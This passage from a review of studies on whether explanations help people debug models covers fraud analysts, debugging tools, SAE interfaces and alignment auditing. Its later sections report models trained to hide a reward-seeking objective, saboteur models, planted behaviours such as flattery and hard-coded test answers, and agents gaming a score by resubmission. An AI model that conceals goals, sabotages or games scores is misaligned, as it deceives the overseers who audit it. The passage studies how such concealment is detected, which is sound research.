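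| Data only | 9.5 | 79 | 76.6 | 5.9 |
| Score | 8.9 | 51 | 82.2 | 2.2 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67 | 81.9 | 3.2 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 66 | 80.9 | 2.8 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6 | 58 | 83.2 | 2.6 |
| Score and random features | 9.0 | 56 | 82.7 | 1.2 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62 | 81.2 | 1.6 |

The score made analysts faster, mostly because they escalated fewer purchases. The ten-minute penalty for escalation accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve regret or accuracy, and analysts were significantly slower with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. The placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones.

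Analysts' decisions had the highest accuracy with LIME, but also the highest regret. Analysts using it blocked fewer legitimate purchases but let more fraud through, which is the costlier mistake. The difference in regret could be due to chance.

Analysts said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, and 27% to 36% of the time with a real explanation. Analysts escalate purchases when they are unsure, yet they escalated no fewer with explanations. Their confidence dropped back with the placebos, so they could tell sensible explanations from nonsense, but this made no visible difference to their decisions.

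The conditions ran in a fixed order, starting with the data alone and ending with the placebos, so some differences may reflect practice. The analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by the end, which would make the placebos look better than they were. One analyst reported that they stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result. But practice doesn't easily explain the rise in confidence, because confidence fell in the last conditions.

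The null result is also imprecise, because only about 75 of the 500 purchases in each condition were fraudulent. Analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations. A true decline of that size would matter to the retailer, but with so few frauds the difference could be due to chance. The study therefore provides no evidence of a benefit and can't rule out some harm.

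### The earlier study with the same analysts

The 2022 experiment revised an earlier one from *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) and used the same retailer, analysts and explanation methods.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent purchases | 50% | 15%, as in real reviews |
| Choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Main measures | Accuracy and time | Regret and time |
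| Accuracy with data only | 62% | 77% |
| Accuracy with the score | 51% | 82% |
| Accuracy with score and explanation | 57% to 60% | 81% to 83% |

In 2021, the score appeared to worsen the analysts' judgement, and the explanations appeared to reverse part of the decline. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this recovery as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. Even the drop from 62% to 51% was significant only by the lenient threshold that Jesus and colleagues had chosen (*p* = 0.08), with 200 purchases in each condition.

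The unrealistic share of fraud may have confused analysts who expected most purchases to be legitimate. But its arithmetic effect on accuracy doesn't explain the reversal. If we recalculate the 2022 results for a sample that is half fraudulent, the score still helps, with accuracy of about 69% with the score and 65% with the data. Either the analysts behaved differently or the small 2021 samples were misleading. The second study changed too many things at once to tell which.

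### Explanations that developers could check

Two experiments with developers had better results. Both tested explanations of how a program behaved when it ran.

Ko and Myers (2009), in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*, tested a tool that records a program as it runs and lets developers ask questions about the program's output. For example, if a drawing program produces the wrong colour, a developer can click on the line she has drawn and select the question of why it has that colour. The Whyline traces the colour back through the recording to the statement that created it, where she can see that the code used the green slider's value for the blue part of the colour.

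Twenty master's students in software engineering, with a median of 1.5 years in industry, investigated two real bugs in a program of 150,000 lines. Half used the Whyline and half used an ordinary debugger in the same interface, so differences in layout could not explain the result. Participants had 30 minutes per bug to find the cause and recommend a change.

| | Whyline | Ordinary debugger |
|---|---|---|
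| Solved the first bug | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Solved the second bug | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

On the first bug, Whyline users succeeded about three times as often as the other group and took about half as long. Speed did not differ on the second bug because most people in both groups ran out of time. The result for the first bug is strong even with so few people. The difference in success on the second bug is weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small groups, gives *p* = 0.09 instead of the reported value below 0.05. Neither group could edit the program, which may have hurt people who normally debug by changing code and running it again.

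The Whyline often led people to the faulty method without helping them understand what was wrong with it. It had no information about what the program was supposed to do, so developers still had to work out the fault themselves.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable automated debugging via large language model-driven scientific debugging*, tested AutoSD, which writes a repair for a bug and shows the investigation behind it:

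1. A language model proposes a hypothesis about the bug and an experiment to test it, such as printing a variable at a certain line.
2. An ordinary debugger runs the experiment and returns the actual result.
3. The language model decides whether the result supports the hypothesis, and either tries another or writes a repair.

In one case, the repair added a command to convert text to lower case, which could seem arbitrary. The explanation showed that the program had received the value "Chunked" with a capital letter. A reviewer who doubted this could stop the program at the same line and check the value.

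Twenty people, six of them professional developers, each judged whether six repairs were correct, and saw explanations for three of them, chosen at random. The study used 12 repairs in total, eight correct and four incorrect. Participants judged five of the six repairs to real bugs more accurately with explanations, and the overall effect on accuracy was statistically significant. They took about the same time with or without explanations.

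The benefit was less clear for the six artificial bugs, where accuracy rose for two repairs and fell for one. Participants who misjudged that last repair had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. Only 10 participants judged each repair, about five of them with the explanation, so the results for individual repairs are uncertain.

AutoSD failed to confirm any of its hypotheses about one bug and wrote an incorrect repair. Only 16% of participants found the explanation helpful, but those who saw it judged the repair more accurately than those who didn't, perhaps because it showed how weak the case for the repair was. Overall, 55% of participants were satisfied with the explanations, but only one of the six professionals was. Several wanted shorter explanations with links to the program's specification.

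Unlike feature attributions, which describe what influenced the model, the recorded values in these explanations describe the code itself. A developer can compare a recorded value with what the program should do, and can rerun the program if she doubts it. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make an answer easy to verify.

Running the code also improved AutoSD's own output. When Kang and colleagues let the language model invent the debugger's results, the share of attempts that passed all the tests fell from 73% to 63%. AutoSD's signal that it had finished debugging became misleading too. Repairs that carried the signal were 12 percentage points more likely to pass when the results were real, but 11 points less likely when they were invented.

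Neither experiment proves that checkable evidence caused the difference in people's results. The Whyline also saved its users from searching through a huge program, and nobody in the AutoSD study saw a placebo or an explanation without recorded values. In a direct test, developers would judge the same repairs with recorded values, with attributions, or with invented values that look equally convincing.

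### What the pooled evidence shows

Most research on AI-assisted decisions involves other kinds of work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It distinguishes *augmentation*, when people with AI do better than people alone, from *synergy*, when they do better than both people alone and AI alone. On average there was no synergy, and the combinations did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, which include most tests of explanations.

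*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer meta-analysis that updates automatically, finds more augmentation in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). But augmentation compares people who have the AI with people who don't, so it includes the effect of the AI's prediction as well as the explanation. The experiments with explanations may also have had more accurate models or easier tasks, since nobody assigned explanations to experiments at random. A comparison with predictions alone is more relevant, and *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2022 meta-analysis in which explanations often brought no improvement over predictions alone.

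*AutoAnalysis* also finds that online crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did. Null results from crowdworkers, such as those in the age-guessing trial, may therefore understate what practitioners could gain. But the fraud analysts' results show that expertise doesn't guarantee a benefit.

### How over-reliance can hide in an average

An explanation can change developers' decisions without changing how many are right. Suppose a model gives advice on 100 code changes and is right about 80. Developers make a mistake when they reject right advice or accept wrong advice.

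| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| With explanation | 64 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 70 |

The explanation made developers more likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong. They gained four correct decisions by trusting good advice and lost four by trusting bad advice, so their overall accuracy did not change. Reporting only overall accuracy would hide this over-reliance and make the explanation appear to have no effect.

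Kayser and colleagues found a similar pattern with the X-rays. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly whether participants saw no explanation, a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw only written explanations were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than people who saw both kinds, and 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw only heatmaps. Participants nevertheless preferred written explanations most and heatmaps least. They also thought the AI was less accurate with heatmaps than with written explanations, though the researchers had made it equally accurate in all conditions.

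Language models that write fluent explanations could make this worse. In the 2026 experiments on persuasive explanations, people relied on the AI more but were no more accurate on average. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as their reliance on right ones, and sometimes more.

A null result may come from over-reliance, or the fraud analysts may have found nothing new in the explanations. To tell these cases apart, researchers should report accuracy separately for when the model's advice was right and when it was wrong. This takes planning, because a participant who makes 20 decisions with a model that is right 90% of the time will see only two errors. Adding more errors gives a better estimate of over-reliance but makes the model look less reliable than it is, so participants may become more suspicious than they would be at work. A team could run the main comparison at the real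 error rate and show extra errors to a separate group.

### What happens when developers use explanations at work

In an experiment, someone has already installed the tool and made it work with the model, but developers elsewhere have to do this themselves. In *From Questions to Insights*, Roy, Mondal and colleagues (2025) classified 663 questions about explanation tools on the programming forum Stack Overflow and surveyed 52 practitioners, 19 of them academics.

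| Obstacle | Share of forum questions | Named by practitioners as the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the tool to a particular model | 31% | 19% |
| Charts and plots | 30% | 6% |
| Incompatible software | 20% | 8% |
| Installation | 8% | 12% |
| Slow or resource-hungry tools | 7% | 10% |
| Conflicting explanations | 2% | 37% |

The researchers suggest that people notice conflicts between explanations only after they get the tools running. The forum may also account for some of the gap, because Stack Overflow is better suited to questions about error messages than to the question of whether to believe SHAP or LIME, which may have no answer that anyone can post. Either way, laboratory studies that show participants one explanation from a working tool leave out the obstacles that practitioners mention most.

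Logs can show how often developers open explanations at work, whether they run a test afterwards, and whether they stop opening them after a few weeks. But it would be a mistake to use the logs to compare decisions made with and without an explanation, because developers probably open explanations when a case is difficult. The tool could then appear to cause errors even if it prevented some.

A *staged rollout* avoids this problem. Every team eventually gets the tool, but in random order, and researchers compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. They should count everyone in a team that has the tool, including developers who never open it, because leaving those people out would bring back the same bias. This comparison measures the effect of making the tool available, which is what a company needs to know when deciding whether to buy it.

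A rollout also lets people learn from their mistakes. The fraud analysts normally received regular feedback on their errors but got little during the experiment. This difference may matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzes the studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and identifies feedback on results and AI explanations as promising ways to improve joint performance. It calls for experiments that test this directly.

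Rollouts need more data than the same comparison would with independent decisions, because decisions from the same team are correlated. Suppose each team makes 500 decisions a month, and any two decisions from the same team have a correlation of 0.02. By the earlier formula, detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in one month would take seven teams with the tool and seven without, or about 7,000 decisions in total. With a correlation of 0.05, it would take about 15 teams on each side.

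The right answers are also harder to obtain. A bug report may expose a faulty function months after a developer accepts it, but nobody may ever find out that she rejected a sound one. To catch those mistakes, the company would have to test a random sample of rejected code as well.

A rollout of the whole tool would compare teams that have both the prediction and the explanation with teams that have neither. To measure what the explanation adds, the company could first give every team the prediction, then turn on the explanations for teams in random order.

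## Studies of tools that expose the internal features of language models

Most of the experiments so far tested explanations based on input features or on a program's behaviour. Far fewer have asked people to use a language model's internal features to find a fault, and researchers now often give this work to AI agents instead.

### SAEfarer and its first five users

Kerrigan and colleagues published SAEfarer in September 2026 for developers who want to know why a text classifier makes mistakes. The SAE for their news classifier has thousands of features, too many to read through, so SAEfarer ranks them by how the classifier performed on the articles in which each feature is active on at least one token.

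The user picks a predicted label and a true label, such as "business" and "science or technology". For each feature, the tool calculates how often the classifier made that mistake on the articles in which the feature is active. If a feature is active in 200 articles, and 30 of them are science or technology articles that the classifier labelled as business, the feature scores 15%. The user can also rank features by the share of their articles that the classifier mislabelled in any way.

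A useless feature can reach the top of this ranking by chance. Suppose the classifier is wrong about 10% of all articles, and 1,000 features are each active in 20 articles for reasons unrelated to its mistakes. For about 11 of those features, the classifier will be wrong about 30% or more of the articles in which the feature is active. The tool displays how often each feature is active, so a careful user can discount the rare ones. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that the ranking also treats weak activity like strong activity, although weak activity is noisier. For example, a feature that responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle is also weakly active on "shuttled" in an article that has nothing to do with space. They also note that the ranking shows only a correlation, so a highly ranked feature may not contribute to the errors.

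Five PhD students who did research related to interpretability and already knew about SAEs tried the tool in a pilot. Each joined a two-hour video call, which began with a tutorial and practice questions. They then had 30 minutes to explore the news classifier and were told to focus on how features related to its predictions and errors. Afterwards they filled in the System Usability Scale and gave an interview. Their usability scores ranged from 70 to 90 and averaged 79, compared with the usual benchmark of 68.

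The students' complaints are more informative. SAEfarer shows only a few words around the point where a feature is most active, and the students often wanted the whole article. Without it, they sometimes couldn't tell whether the classifier had made a mistake or the article had the wrong label. A developer needs to know which, because she would correct the model in the first case and the data in the second. Copying a snippet into the tool's test box didn't always reproduce the feature's activity, because that activity could depend on words outside the snippet. Some students found features with no clear meaning, and one said the tool "will be limited by the quality of the SAEs".

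Kerrigan and colleagues ran the pilot to assess SAEfarer's usability and don't claim more than that. They also acknowledge that professionals might explore a model differently from the students. The pilot can't show that SAEfarer improves debugging, because the students had no known fault to find and no decision to make, and nobody did the same work without the tool.

To test whether SAEfarer helps with debugging, researchers could mislabel the video game articles in the training data and ask developers what is wrong with the resulting classifier. The control group should see the same articles and error rates, but with the articles grouped by shared words instead of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Otherwise SAEfarer might appear to help just because it sorts articles by error, which doesn't require an SAE.

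Finding the right feature may not be enough to repair a model. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that SAE features are not yet reliable enough for repairs, because changing one often affects several behaviours, and the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one. They cite a refusal feature that researchers found using chat conversations and that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

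### Auditing games with human teams

In an *auditing game*, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and investigators try to find the flaw without being told what it is. The method is similar to planting faults, as described earlier, except that the model may also have learned to hide the flaw.

The best-known example is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* by Marks and colleagues (2025). They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude to seek high scores from reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training, even when this conflicted with what people wanted. Claude learned of 52 invented biases in these reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained it to hide its objective when asked about it.

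Four teams investigated, and according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data all found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and failed despite extensive efforts. Marks said audits like this take human teams a few days.

Researchers also used SAEs to find features that were active when the model was considering its objective, even during innocent requests. But the game doesn't show how much these features contributed to the teams' success, because the successful teams could also read training data, which might have revealed the invented biases without any SAE. Another technique made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This sometimes revealed the objective, because the model had learned to hide it only in its role as the assistant.

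Four teams is also a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly three teams were going to succeed, there would still be a one in four chance that the team without the weights would be the one to fail. To isolate the value of SAEs, researchers would have to give every team the same weights and data and assign the SAE at random. This would take many teams, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) notes that people who have learned the answer can't play again. Anthropic has made it easier for other groups to run the game by rebuilding the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and releasing it with its training data.

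A later game included models that had not been trained to sabotage, as a test of detection should. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of Claude and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work. An AI agent ran about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A researcher who audits models before real releases then read the results and correctly classified all five within two hours.

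The agent's own reports exposed only one saboteur. The agent had usually detected sabotage in single conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them, because even the harmless models often behaved oddly. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The game relied on conversations rather than internal features and had only one human auditor, but it is a rare comparison of an agent working alone with a person using the agent's output.

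### Measuring uplift with agents

Agents have nevertheless taken over much of this research, since researchers can run them as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that one agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Sheshadri and colleagues went further and used an agent to compare tools:

1. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or writing the expected test answers directly into code.
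2. They made four versions for each behaviour, which gave 56 models. Some learned from example conversations and others from documents describing the behaviour, and each kind then had one of two forms of training against confessing.
3. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, using either chat alone or chat with one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.
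4. A language model checked whether any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

A tool's *uplift* is the success rate with the tool minus the success rate with chat alone.

| Extra tool | Success rate | Uplift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | – |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Automated writing of user messages | 53.2% | +17.7 |
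| Automated openings for the model's answers | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Adjusting internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

The three best tools use a second language model to write many varied prompts, and return the tested model's answers to the agent. They use no information from inside the tested model. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped little on any kind of model.

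There were exceptions for particular behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat, eight with the SAE, and 14 or 15 with each of three other tools. In another case, the SAE showed features for competitive programming problems in the model that wrote test answers into its code. This was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Similarly, in Parnin and Orso's 2011 study, most of the people who clicked on the faulty line kept searching.

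Tools that had produced good evidence in separate tests often failed to help the agent, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tools. It never tried basic text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Noisy tools also distracted the agent from questions that would have worked.

The results also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. On the easiest group, the five tools that use internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the more effective training against confessing, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. A tool tested on only one kind of model could therefore look much better or worse than it is.

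The main score ignores false alarms, as in many of the studies with people. Every model had a hidden behaviour, and nine wrong guesses did not lower the agent's score if the tenth was right. Yet models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have. A developer who had to investigate ten suspicions about each model, including models with no faults, might prefer a tool that found slightly fewer faults but raised fewer false alarms.

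### Testing explanations of natural behaviour

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy for internal tools to detect, because narrow training can leave traces in a model's activity that are unrelated to the conversation. An investigator can therefore look for anything out of place. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted.

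In one example, a script defines `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. A call to `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore returns values from 2 to 11, but Google's model Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused the mistake.

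A *counterfactual experiment* changes one thing in the prompt and runs the model again to see whether the behaviour changes. Karvonen and colleagues had an agent find thousands of odd behaviours and test possible causes this way. They turned the results into claims such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15.

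A second agent saw the conversation and the claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Sometimes it also had one of three tools that read Gemma's internal activity: an SAE, an activation oracle (a language model that answers questions about the activity), or a natural-language autoencoder (which describes the activity at each token in words). The table gives the chance that the agent rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

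| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two tools clearly hurt Gemini's performance. Changing how much tool output the agent could request made no real difference. The study covered 1,294 claims, which was enough to rule out more than a very small benefit for Opus.

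The agents did respond to the tools. With the autoencoder, Opus became more reluctant to say that an edit would matter, but no better at telling which edits did. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. By the signal detection formulas given earlier, *d*′ hardly changed (1.26 without the tool and 1.21 with it), while *c* rose from 0.02 to 0.27.

The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour but didn't connect them. Only three of the 479 true claims had a description stating that one caused the other. Some descriptions were plausible but misleading. In one case, Gemma had filled in the name of a streaming channel, "xqc", by copying a default value from an unrelated part of the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the agent concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity. Without the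 descriptions, the agent had noticed where the name came from.

Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with earlier auditing games in which such tools had helped. For SAEs, the contrast is weaker than they suggest, because *AuditBench* also found little benefit.

The agents could not edit the prompt or interfere with the model's internal activity, as a developer normally would next, because that would have revealed the answer. A developer who suspects the parameter names are the cause can rename them and run the model again, and a complete automated investigation like this cost about $1 to $2. An internal tool would have to offer more than that. The researchers agree that such tools matter most where nobody can run a clean experiment, such as when checking whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test but didn't say so. Their null result is discouraging for those cases but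 not conclusive. Barez and colleagues also consider it unclear whether current internal methods are sufficient for the most important safety failures.

### A language model in the role of the participants

The agents in these studies acted as investigators themselves, whereas Guo and colleagues, whose decision framework appeared earlier, used a language model to simulate human decisions. They trained two small models, one on toxic comments and one on non-toxic ones. A third model, Qwen3-14B, read a prompt and the text one of them had generated from it, then judged whether that model was toxic. In some conditions it also received descriptions of one to five SAE features.

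| SAE features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

With five features, Qwen made about four more correct judgements in every hundred. An ideal reasoner would have gained much more, and would have needed only three features to get nearly all of the available benefit. Guo and colleagues conclude that the features contained useful information that Qwen failed to extract, and suggest that training might help.

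No people did the task, so the simulation provides little evidence about whether they would gain more than the simulated 0.04, less or nothing. Qwen3-14B had also written the descriptions of the features, and may interpret its own wording more easily than a developer would. Among the published prompts, only those with features include an instruction to act as a security analyst. This instruction probably doesn't explain the gain, since the prompt with one feature included it too and brought no improvement.

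### Whether agents can stand in for developers

Sometimes the agent is the intended user. Anthropic already uses Claude models to write research code and assess the alignment of new models. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) argues that researchers should build interpretability tools for agents as well as people. A team that wants a debugging tool for its coding agents should test it on those agents, and uplift is then direct evidence that the tool helps them. *Agentic-imodels* adds that it is unclear how well its own tests, which use language models as readers, measure interpretability for people.

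The main argument for using agents to test tools meant for people is that they allow many more tests. *AuditBench* involved nearly 12,000 investigations, compared with four in Marks and colleagues' game. Agents also don't remember previous runs, so the same agent can investigate a model with and without a tool without the first investigation affecting the second. Researchers can try dozens of versions of a tool with agents and invite developers to test only the best few.

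One objection to testing with agents is that they don't see the same display as people. An agent typically receives an SAE's output as a list of features with written descriptions, while SAEfarer shows people histograms, coloured underlining and heatmaps. A test with the list therefore can't reveal that users misread the heatmap or never scroll down to the right feature. Another objection is that agents don't get tired or face release deadlines, so a tool that helps mainly by saving attention may help a tired or rushed developer but do nothing for an agent.

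Agents and people also differ in what they know at the start. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the agents did well from the conversation alone. In a separate check, the researchers asked older Claude models to guess, from a description, the causes of four behaviours that others had explained using the autoencoder. For every behaviour, the first three guesses included the right cause at least 60% of the time. A tool can add little for a reader who guesses that well, but developers who guess less well would have more to gain if they could understand the output.

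The autoencoder's effect also varied between agents. It barely changed the scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus but lowered Gemini's by 0.139, so a researcher who had tested only Gemini would have reported that the tool does serious harm. Results should therefore at least agree across several agents before anyone generalises them to people.

Agents can also exploit the scoring. *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), which had agents develop methods for fixing alignment failures, excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. Human participants can also distort results, but in different ways, such as by trying to please the researcher.

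In *AuditBench*, a simpler test of the tools alone failed to predict the results of a more realistic test in which agents used them. Results with agents could likewise fail to predict results with practitioners, although none of this evidence shows that they do.

### Testing whether agent uplift predicts practitioner uplift

The evidence would have to come from tools that researchers have tested on both groups, and no published study seems to have done this even for one tool. A convincing study could work as follows:

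1. Choose about a dozen tools that vary in how much they help agents. Include a placebo, such as an SAE whose feature names the researchers have shuffled.
2. Choose faulty and sound models, with some natural faults as well as planted ones.
3. Measure each tool's uplift with several different agents, and publish the figures before any person takes part.
4. Randomly assign developers to work with chat alone or with one of the tools, after testing their debugging familiarity.
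5. Check whether the tools that helped agents most also helped developers most.

With 12 tools, the correlation between the two sets of results would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. With five tools it would have to reach 0.88. Noise makes this harder, because it lowers the correlation that researchers observe:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{agents}}\,R_{\text{people}}}$$

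*R* is the reliability of each set of measurements, the share of the measured variation between tools that reflects real differences. Suppose the true correlation is 0.9 and the agents' results have a reliability of 0.95, but the human results have a reliability of only 0.5 because the groups are small. The expected correlation is then 0.62, barely above the threshold.

Larger groups would help, but even with 42 people per group, as in the earlier sample size calculation, 12 tools and a shared control group would require 546 developers. A correlation across all developers could also hide differences between them. Agents might predict experts' results well and beginners' results badly, which would matter to a company that hires mostly beginners.

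A much smaller study could still show that agents are unreliable. Researchers could give developers the tool that helped agents most in *AuditBench*, the tool that hurt them most, and chat alone. If the tool that hurt agents helped developers, or the one that helped agents made no difference to developers, it would be a mistake to let agents decide which tools developers test. If both tools affected developers as they had affected agents, the agents' results would have predicted the developers' results only at the two extremes, and researchers would still need to test tools in the middle of the range, where SAEs currently are.
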